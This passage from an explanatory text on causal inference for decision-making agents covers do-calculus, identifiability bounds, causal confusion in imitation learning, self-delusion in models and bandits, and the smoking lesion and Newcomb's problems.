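Overall, 18.7% of the fast-track patients die, compared with 13.6% of the others, so the fast-track ward looks dangerous. The agent can't adjust for the severity of the illness, but it can calculate the ward's effect in two stages.

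The ward's effect on the antibiotics needs no adjustment, because the two have no common cause. It raises the chance of early antibiotics from 30% to 90%. The effect of the antibiotics on death does need adjustment, because sicker patients are more likely to be in the fast-track ward and so to get antibiotics early. Adjusting for the ward is enough. Averaged over the two wards, the death rate is 12.5% with early antibiotics and 25% with late ones. Combining the two stages gives

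P(death | do(fast-track)) = 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 13.75%

P(death | do(ordinary)) = 0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 25% = 21.25%

The fast-track ward actually prevents about 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. This is the front-door formula. With X for the ward, M for the antibiotics and Y for death, it is

P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(m | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)]

x′ runs over both wards because the second stage averages over all patients. The formula requires that X affects Y only through M, that no back-door path from X to M is open, and that X blocks every back-door path from M to Y. Real wards seldom meet these conditions. If the fast-track ward also had better monitoring, the formula would leave out the lives saved by the monitoring. Both stages would give wrong estimates if nurses gave antibiotics sooner to patients who looked worse.

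### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door and front-door formulas follow from do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl developed in the mid-1990s for turning expressions about actions into expressions about observations. Each rule applies if certain variables are independent in an altered copy of the graph, which a program can check by d-separation. In these rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X or W can be empty.

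**Rule 1: ignore an observation.**

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The agent may do this if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph with the arrows into X removed, which represents the system after the action on X.

**Rule 2: replace an action with an observation.**

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Seeing Z and setting Z have the same implications for Y if X and W d-separate Y from Z after the agent cuts the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Cutting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z, so d-separation here means that all of those paths are blocked.

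**Rule 3: ignore an action.**

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Here the agent first cuts the arrows into X, then cuts the arrows into every member of Z that is not an ancestor of W in the remaining graph. If X and W d-separate Y from Z after both cuts, acting on Z does not change the probability of Y.

The exception in Rule 3 matters when W is an effect of Z. For example, turning a sprinkler on does not change the season, but it changes what we can infer about the season from the sprinkler's sound.

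The back-door derivation used Rule 3 to replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z), and Rule 2 to replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z). The front-door formula takes a few more steps. The agent starts by dividing the cases according to M:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(y | do(x), m) × P(m | do(x))

1. By Rule 2, P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). The only back-door path from the ward to the antibiotics goes through the hidden severity and death, and death is a collider on that path.
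2. By Rule 2 again, P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)). Once the agent has set the ward, severity no longer influences it, so no back-door path connects the antibiotics with death.
3. By Rule 3, P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)). The ward affects death only through the antibiotics, and the agent has now set those.
4. By the back-door formula, P(y | do(m)) = sum over x′ of P(y | m, x′) × P(x′).

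Substituting these results into the first equation gives the front-door formula. Its right-hand side contains no "do" terms, so the agent can calculate the effect from the records.

### Knowing when the records are not enough

An agent that fails to remove every "do" with the rules may simply have missed the right sequence of steps. In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Huang and Valtorta, proved that the three rules are complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the rules will produce a formula for it. Programs can find the formula, or establish that there is none, in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

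A simpler test by Jin Tian and Pearl settles many cases. It uses a graph of only the outcome and its ancestors, with a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden cause. The effect of X is identifiable if no path of only two-headed arrows connects X to any of its children. In the fast-track example, a two-headed arrow connects the ward with death, but the ward's only child is the antibiotics, so the effect passes the test. If the ward also affected death directly, death would also be its child and the effect would fail the test.

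Completeness concerns only what follows from the graph and the exact probabilities, which a hospital has to estimate from a limited number of patients. An agent can sometimes identify more effects by making further assumptions, for example that an effect is linear.

The asthma example shows what it means for an effect not to be identifiable. Suppose doctors chose the 10% of asthmatics who did not receive intensive care partly by how ill they looked, and nobody recorded this. The 30% death rate among these patients may not apply to the others, and the records can't show whether it does. If the doctors' choice was unrelated to risk, 30% of all asthmatics would die without intensive care. If the other 90% were sicker and 60% of them would have died without it, the overall figure would be 57%.

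The agent can still calculate bounds. The records show what happened to the patients who received a treatment, and at worst all the others would have died with it, while at best none would:

P(y and x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y and x) + 1 − P(x)

If all asthmatics got intensive care, between 4.5% and 14.5% of them would die. If none got it, between 3% and 93% would die. The second range is so wide because only one asthmatic in ten went without intensive care. The ranges overlap, so by themselves they don't show which option is better.

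The agent can decide by making one modest assumption, that doctors kept the less seriously ill asthmatics out of intensive care. Those admitted would then have been at least as likely to die without it as those kept out. The death rate is therefore at least 30% without intensive care and at most 14.5% with it. The agent should keep sending asthmatics to intensive care, even though it can't calculate exactly how many lives this saves.

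In other cases the bounds are too wide to help. If Charig and colleagues had not recorded stone sizes, the agent could have concluded only that the success rate was between 39% and 89% for A and between 41% and 91% for B. It would need another source of information, such as an experiment. Assigning treatments at random removes the arrows into the treatment, so the success rate among patients who receive A is an unbiased estimate of the rate if everyone received it. Pearl notes that the graph may also suggest a different experiment that would make the effect identifiable.

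Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Nobody could justify sending asthmatics home at random to measure the 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising access to the predictions instead, so that only some doctors see them. The doctors remain responsible for each patient's care, and comparing the two groups of patients shows whether using the model improves outcomes.

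## Driving by imitation: copying actions without their causes

The pneumonia programs learned from the results of doctors' decisions, but a driving program can learn by copying people's decisions. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record a car's camera images and its human driver's actions, then train a program to predict the actions from the images. The program drives by carrying out the actions it predicts. Engineers don't have to define good driving or let an untrained program practise in traffic. But some of the best predictors of a driver's actions have no influence on the driver, and a program that relies on them can fail as soon as it controls the car.

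### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine training two driving programs on the same recordings. The first program's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second program's images have the dashboard blacked out. Both programs predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. This mistake is called causal confusion.

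The graph has two branches:

earlier hazard → earlier braking → brake light

earlier hazard → present hazard → present braking

A hazard such as a pedestrian in the road usually lasts for many frames of video, and the dashboard brake light shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. The earlier hazard is therefore a common cause of the light and the present braking. Knowing the present hazard blocks the path between them, so the light would not help a program that recognised every hazard. But the light is much easier to recognise than a pedestrian about to step off a kerb.

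Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames, drives on for 180, and repeats this pattern. The light lags one frame behind, so it matches the driver's present action in 198 of every 200 frames. A program that brakes exactly when the light is on is right 99% of the time on the recordings. On the road, the light starts off, so the program doesn't brake. The light then stays off, and the car never brakes. A program that used the view of the road and was right in 97% of frames would be much safer, despite its lower accuracy on the recordings.

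Putting the program in charge is a soft intervention on braking, like the change of triage policy in the pneumonia example. The program's estimate of P(braking | light) was correct only while the human was driving. To copy the driver safely, the program needs P(braking | do(light)), which describes what the driver would do if somebody else switched the light on or off, and the driver would ignore the change.

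### When more information makes driving worse

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without a record of the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, this record was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the actions in new demonstrations almost perfectly. But when performing the tasks themselves, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never did as well. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately.

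In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They compared a program that received the car's recent path with one that did not.

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

The program given the recent path predicted the demonstrator better but drove about half as far. It also collided about twice as often, although the collision counts varied widely. This evidence is less direct than that from the five tasks, because a recent path contains more than the driver's previous action.

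### Trying out the possible graphs

Each of the n variables that a program receives either influences the demonstrator or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network for all of them. At each training step they pick a graph at random, blank out the variables that have no influence in that graph, and mark in the network's input which ones are blanked out. The trained network contains a policy for every graph.

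The program can choose between the graphs in one of two ways. It can perform the task with different graphs and record the total reward from each trial. A linear regression estimates how much each variable helps, and the program tries promising graphs more often until it settles on one. Alternatively, it can collect the situations in which its policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do. For example, when the brake light is off and there is a pedestrian ahead, the expert would brake but a policy that relies on the light would not.

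In MountainCar and Hopper, the program found the right graph and recovered most of the lost performance after a few dozen trials. GAIL, a method that compares whole runs with the demonstrator's, needed about 1,500 trials to do as well in Hopper. Asking the expert also worked with few queries, whereas DAgger, the standard way to have an expert label the situations a program gets into, needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper for similar results.

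For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. Trials then removed the whole effect of the misleading number in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, but expert queries did not help. The method also needs variables that separate causes from irrelevant clues. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three variables together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They had planted the misleading clue themselves in every task. A real car also could not safely test wrong graphs in traffic.

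Finding the graph from the recordings alone would be safer, but this failed even in MountainCar. Each variable carried information about the demonstrator's action, but almost none (less than 0.03 bits) once the previous state and action were known. A standard statistical test would indicate that no variable influenced the demonstrator. The present state follows almost exactly from the previous state and action, so it adds almost no information even though the demonstrator responds to it.

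Later work has mostly addressed particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with programs that copy the previous action, so it can use a simpler method that needs no trials. The remedies for driving programs in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) include randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and letting the program practise in a simulator for rewards.

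According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), causal confusion remains a hazard, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version of it works on another. Its examples include cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It also notes a rival explanation, covariate shift, in which a program's own actions lead it into situations that are missing from the recordings. De Haan and colleagues think causal confusion is often why this shift does so much damage. Under either explanation, asking an expert about the new situations should help, but it is expensive.

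### When the driver saw something the program cannot see

A program can also fail because it has too little information. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a program that learns from drone recordings of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see.

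In the simplest version, the traffic and the tail light each have two values, 0 and 1. Accelerating is right if the values match and wrong if they differ. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, the tail light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the traffic, so the driver accelerates half the time in either kind of traffic. A program that copies these frequencies perfectly chooses at random. Its average reward is 0.5, and more recordings would not improve it.

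Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the graph and the recordings are enough to find a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards, whatever the probabilities in the network. The recordings don't have to include the rewards. They prove that this is possible exactly when the program can see a set of variables Z, none of them effects of the action, that meets the following condition:

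- After cutting the arrows out of the action, Z d-separates the action from the reward.

The program should then copy P(action | Z). This is the back-door rule with the added requirement that the program can see Z when it acts.

A program that observes everything the expert responded to can always meet the condition. In the brake-light example, it can observe the hazard and only has to use the right variables. On the motorway, the path action ← tail light → reward stays open, so no policy is guaranteed to match the driver. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the reward, copying the driver's response to the traffic would be enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats both kinds of error as cases of a hidden common cause, which in the brake-light example is the road hazard.

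Imitability is different from identifiability. A program may be able to match an expert without being able to calculate how good any action is. In a front-door graph, it may be able to calculate the effect of each action but have no general way to match the expert. Even then, the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes reveal a matching policy, and Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for one.

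They also found that using an extra variable can do harm. In a modified set of motorway recordings, the tail light and the weather both affected the braking of a car in the left lane, which makes that braking a collider. The weather also affected the reward, while the tail light affected the driver but did not directly affect the reward. A program that ignored the left car's braking matched the driver's rewards almost exactly, with a gap of 0.002 between the two distributions (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.29 for a program that used it.

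Hidden information is still a problem in driving research. In the simulator CARLA, engineers usually record an automated expert that knows the exact position and speed of everything nearby, then train a student that has only cameras and other sensors. The expert may brake for a pedestrian the student can't see. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed the expert so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the student's view. They also made it drive more slowly in the dark and in heavy rain, and rely less on exact speeds.

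With the same student design and amount of data, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on one of short routes. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The expert's own score stayed the same, so better driving by the expert doesn't explain the student's improvement. But the new expert was also more cautious, so hidden information may account for only part of the gain.

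The student still tended to steer straight for the next navigation point, even when an obstacle was in the way. It received only one point on the detailed route that the expert had followed. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this tendency by giving the student three points and changing how the network used them, which raised the long-route score to 42.1. However, the student then left its route more often, because steering for the next point had also brought it back after mistakes.

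### A program that believes its own guesses

A program that knows less than the expert can also mislead itself while it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The program learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. The graph has three arrows: location → choice, location → contents and choice → contents.

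When the program sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

When the program itself has to choose, it picks a box at random, say box 1, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it conditions on this choice as though the expert had made it, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that it will find the prize. The result would have been the same for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

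The program should treat its choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from location to choice:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 0.5

It should therefore expect the prize with probability 50%.

Self-delusion can survive contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also tested a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. The expert in the recordings pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the program starts with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The best arm loses a third as often as the others, so the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to 8%. But a program that treats its own choice as the expert's raises the probability to 33%, because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. Each further pull of arm 3 at least doubles the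 program's odds for it against any other arm, whether or not the arm pays.

In three runs of twenty pulls each, the program that conditioned on its own choices settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In one run it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five times. The program that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms, and by the end of each run it was mostly pulling the best one. It learned from the payments but not from the fact that it had chosen an arm.

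For a language model, the words it generates are actions and the user's words are observations. People who write about a restaurant's menu have often read it. If a model guesses that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the guess becomes part of the text it continues, where it looks like a statement by someone who knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues) describes this as the model treating its actions as evidence for observations that nobody made. The effect should be small when the conversation contains clear evidence about the facts.

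Ortega and colleagues propose to prevent self-delusion during training. The program chooses an action and continues from the result, while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been. The program learns to predict the expert's action in situations that its own choices have produced. Recordings can't replace the expert, however many are collected, because each shows only what followed the expert's choice. Another recording in which the expert made the same choice as the program doesn't help either, since the prize may have been in a different box.

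### Learning from one's own actions

A program that had learned by opening the boxes itself would not have this problem. It would have found the prize half the time, so its records would give P(prize | open 1) = 0.5, the same as for the intervention. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) shows that this holds generally for online learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The agent can see whatever led it to act, so no hidden common cause connects its actions with their results, and conditional probabilities estimated from its experience are therefore causal. In offline learning, somebody else may have collected the data, so conditional probabilities estimated from it may not be causal.

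In their example, an athlete shoots only when she is healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores if she is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is healthy half the time. Her coach has records of her position but not of her health, and sees that half her close-range shots score. If the coach ordered her to shoot every time she was close, only a quarter would score, because she would also shoot when unwell. The athlete knows her own health, so she can expect a 50% chance of scoring from close range whenever she is healthy.

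The published version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), states more precisely that the learner must be able to carry out the policy that produced the data, which means seeing everything that policy used. An agent that explores for itself meets this condition. So does a program that learns Go from recorded games, because both players see the whole board, but a program that learns from drone recordings does not. By the same reasoning, an agent's own records can mislead it if they omit something it used to choose. It is less clear what an agent should infer from a choice that someone else has already predicted.

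Even an online agent needs a causal model for some counterfactual questions. If the athlete passes and her team fails to score, she can't judge from her past success rate alone whether a shot would have gone in this time, because the failure may be evidence about the goalkeeper.

Letting the program act also reduces causal confusion, because a program that never brakes soon gets a low reward. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the misleading clue. But it needed many trials, and a large part of the reason for imitating a human driver was to avoid them.

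### Language models that repeat their mistakes

Language models first learn to imitate human text, and many then learn from the results of their own outputs through reinforcement learning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' past errors influence their later answers. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. They marked a new answer correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so an old error did not automatically make later answers wrong.

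The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text assigns a higher probability to further errors after a history full of them. This resembles self-delusion, where the hidden fact is how reliable the writer is. Reasoning models are usually trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which would fit Schulte and Poupart's argument, but the reasoning itself could also explain the difference.

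Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found a more persistent effect in 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10–20% when the text contained failed attempts, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect. Self-delusion alone can't easily explain this, because an attempt known to be wrong is no longer good evidence of what an expert would do. The models may simply be copying the text in their context.

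Slot-machine tests are closer to the test by Ortega and colleagues. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the small model Gemma2 2B tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even when that arm gave low rewards. The larger 27B version repeated the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, but it stuck to the best arm it had tried and left others untested.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model a choice between two equally good arms. The models almost always began with the same arm and tended to stay with it after an early win, whereas people divided their choices evenly. This didn't reduce the models' expected rewards, and when one arm was better they moved towards it, though not as much as they should have. Staying with an arm that has produced rewards reflects ordinary caution about the alternatives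 as much as self-delusion. Caution is a weaker explanation for Gemma2 2B's habit, because there was little reason to favour the arm it kept choosing except that it had chosen that arm before.

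## Slot machines, smokers and a predictor: when the agent's choice is itself evidence

The intervention formula removes the arrows into an action, as though the choice came from outside the system. This is correct when a coin flip decides the action, but people and programs choose for reasons. The causes of a choice may also affect its result, or somebody may have learned of those causes and acted first. A rigged casino, a smoker with a dangerous lesion and a predictor who fills a box with money are increasingly difficult cases for the formula.

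### A casino that exploits its gamblers' habits

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent must choose between options whose payouts it has to learn. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two machines. The casino has discovered that a gambler's choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Sober gamblers choose machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they are blinking, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know this. The machines sense both factors and adjust the chance of winning. The four combinations of these factors are equally common, and an asterisk marks the machine that gamblers choose in each.

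| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Gamblers who choose machine 1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with them blinking, so they win 15% of the time on average. Those who choose machine 2 also win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors recruit random gamblers and pay them to play a random machine. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, the average of its row, so the casino passes the inspection.

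| | Observed win rate | Randomised win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 30% |
| Machine 2 | 15% | 30% |

Neither column gives a gambler any reason to prefer one machine, but the difference between the columns is informative. The inspectors' coin sends half the gamblers to the machine they would have chosen anyway, where they win 15% of the time. For the overall rate to be 30%, the other half must win 45% of the time:

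30% = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45%

A gambler should therefore notice which machine she is about to play, and play the other one. This triples her chance of winning, even if she learns nothing about drink or lights. Seeing both factors would not improve her chance further, because the unmarked machine is better in every column.

Bareinboim and colleagues call this the regret decision criterion. If x is the machine the agent is inclined to play, it should choose the machine a with the highest value of

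P(win | do(play a), inclined to play x)

This is a counterfactual quantity, the chance that a gambler who was about to play x would have won by playing a. In the graph, the hidden factors influence both the inclination and the payout, but they influence the final choice only through the inclination, so knowing the inclination blocks the back-door path from choice to payout. The gambler still treats her final choice as an intervention, and her inclination as an observation made beforehand.

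With two machines, the agent can calculate the 45% by subtraction, as above, but with more it generally has to experiment. It forms an intention, stops before acting on it, picks a machine at random, and records the results separately for each intention.

Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and averaged the results. They measured regret, which is how many fewer wins a method gets than a player who always knows the better machine. Thompson sampling, a standard method, picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Bareinboim and colleagues compared this method with a version that also took account of the inclination, and with a causal version that both used the inclination and started with the observed win rates.

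| | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| With inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal version | 0.9 | 4.7 |

In the first casino, ordinary Thompson sampling did no better than guessing, which loses 15 wins per 100 plays. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that its regret grows in proportion to the number of plays, so more practice would not have helped. Most of the improvement came from recording the gambler's inclination. The causal version saved about ten more wins because it started with data on how often gamblers win when they follow their inclination, and had to learn only what happens when they don't. It also favoured whichever machine was ahead.

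In the second casino, gamblers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but in a randomised trial machine 2 wins slightly more often, 37.5% of the time against 35%. The best policy is again to always play the machine the gambler is not inclined towards. Gamblers inclined towards machine 1 then win 60% of the time and the others 30%, an average of 45%. An agent that relied on either set of records alone would always play the same machine and win less often.

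Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy that uses the agent's inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it, because an agent that knows its inclination can always disregard it. The two policies do equally well if no hidden cause connects the inclination with the result. A doctor's first thought about a prescription may reflect something about the patient that is not in the records, so a program that replaces the doctor entirely may lose useful information. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a planning method for a program that can ask for the human's intended action only a limited number of times.

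Such information can't always be acted on. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. The 45% also applies only while a gambler's inclination has the same causes as before. It no longer applies if she begins to feel drawn to a machine because she expects to end up playing it.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

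The casino's gamblers could gain by using their inclinations as evidence, but philosophers have worried more about agents who use their own acts as evidence. In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000.

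The structure is the same as in the example of Cheryl's bananas and migraines, and the same two calculations disagree. *Evidential decision theory* conditions on the act, while *causal decision theory* uses the act's effects, which in a causal network means treating it as an intervention. To compare them, suppose that half of all people have the lesion. It gives 90% of them an urge to smoke, which only 10% of other people feel. Of those with the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. (These extra numbers are invented.)

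Among smokers, 80% get cancer, compared with 25% of non-smokers. An agent that conditions on its act values smoking at about 196,000 and abstaining at about 749,000, so it abstains, although smoking is pleasant and harmless here. If the agent instead treats smoking as an intervention, it puts the chance of cancer at 50% either way. Smoking is then worth 501,000 and abstaining 500,000, so the agent smokes.

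Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a real agent would know whether it felt an urge to smoke. Once the agent takes this urge, the "tickle", into account, its act gives no further evidence about the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the tickle defence, in the 1980s.

| What the agent knows | Chance of cancer if it smokes | Chance of cancer if it abstains |
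|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its urges | 80% | 25% |
| It has the urge | 89% | 89% |
| It does not have the urge | 11% | 11% |

Feeling the urge is evidence of the lesion, but the agent already has that evidence when it chooses. In each of the last two rows, smoking is better by 1,000, which is also the answer from intervening. The urge d-separates smoking from the lesion because it blocks the only path between them. In the casino, the gambler's inclination likewise separated the choice of machine from the drink and the lights.

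The defence works only if the agent knows enough about itself. If the lesion also weakened people's willpower without their noticing, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion even after the agent accounted for its urge to smoke. An agent that conditioned on the act would again abstain for no good reason.

The smoking lesion problem also assumes a correlation between smoking and the lesion that could not exist if everyone reasoned evidentially and ignored their urges, because nobody would smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the evidential agent must live among people who decide differently, without knowing that they do. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes a similar point with a causal graph. If everyone followed evidential or causal decision theory, their theory and beliefs would determine whether they smoked, so a lesion that affected neither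 could not influence the choice. Although Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory, they recommend that philosophers stop using the smoking lesion to test it.

### A predictor who has already filled the box

Newcomb's problem is harder because the hidden factor is a prediction of the choice itself. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with first discussing it in print, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

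One way to draw the graph is with the agent's disposition as a common cause:

disposition → act → money

disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → money

An agent that conditions on taking one box expects the opaque box to be full with probability 99%. If it conditions on taking both, the probability is 1%:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

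An agent that treats its act as an intervention cuts the arrow from its disposition to its act. The probability p that the opaque box is full then doesn't depend on what the agent does. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent concludes that it should take both, whatever the value of p.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for the two calculations to conflict. If she is right with probability R, conditioning favours one box when

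R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which is true whenever R is above 50.05%. Neal argues that a real predictor could do this well by exploiting statistical patterns in people's choices, with no technology that doesn't exist today.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the evidential agent's network for the smoking lesion also fits this problem if the lesion is relabelled as the disposition to take both boxes and death as the empty box. The tickle defence also applies. If the predictor relies only on an inclination that the agent can feel, then once the agent has noticed the inclination, its act gives no further evidence about the prediction, and an evidential agent will also take both boxes. Neal excludes such cases by stipulating that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including its first inclination, may change the probability that the prediction matches its choice. The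 predictor must therefore know something relevant that the agent does not.

### Setting the policy instead of the act

The answer changes if the agent's decision sets a different node. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives each variable an extra parent that represents its mechanism, much like the mechanism nodes in the printer troubleshooter. The act's mechanism is the agent's policy, and the predictor's method responds to that policy. Setting the policy cuts the arrows into it, but the policy still influences both the act and the prediction.

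| Calculation | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Set the act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Set the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the act and setting the policy are different experiments, so they can give opposite results without contradiction. If somebody tossed a coin after the predictor had left to decide whether each participant took one box or both, those who took both would get $1,000 more on average. If somebody instead randomly assigned each participant a policy before the predictor examined them, and she remained 99% accurate, those with the policy of taking both would get $979,000 less on average. MacDermott and colleagues note that the experiment on acts works only if the predictor can't foresee the assignment.

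The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a change of policy would affect her. Sjölander considers an official who could teach everyone either causal or evidential decision theory. In his graph, an arrow runs from a person's decision theory to the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching causal instead of evidential theory raises the chance that the predictor expects the person to take both boxes. The average gain from teaching causal theory is then

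$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

Teaching causal theory is better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a new theory does not change her predictions, so Δ is zero and they should learn to take both boxes. If she can detect how they reason, perhaps from their eye movements or brain activity, Δ may be close to 1. She might have the same record of accuracy in both cases, because age and education can be correlated with how people reason.

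Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion in what an advance commitment can change. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal decision theorist who can bind herself in advance. Before the prediction, she would gladly commit to taking one box, because this makes the predictor more likely to fill it. But she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not affect whether she has the lesion.

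This matters for artificial agents, whose code other agents may be able to inspect or copy. A designer who chooses a program before the predictor reads it can causally influence the prediction, so in this problem causal and evidential decision theorists should both recommend a program that takes one box. They disagree about what an agent should do once the box has been filled.

### Which variable does a decision set?

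Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, defines an agent's options as interventions, do(X = x). He argues that people who chose by conditioning would avoid going to the doctor so as to lower the probability that they were seriously ill. He believes that structural causal models, which make each variable a function of its causes, have settled the debate. These models settle how to calculate the effect of setting a given variable, but not which variable to intervene on. Newcomb's problem, for example, can be modelled with an intervention on the act or on the policy.

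In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that the two camps disagree mostly because one conditions on an event, such as smoking, and the other on an action that brings the event about. In a passage Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they hold that the camps share the same normative principles but disagree about whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides. This fits Pearl's device of conditioning on an extra parent of the sprinkler instead of intervening on the sprinkler itself. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, likewise argues that probabilities after an intervention can be considered a kind of conditional probability.

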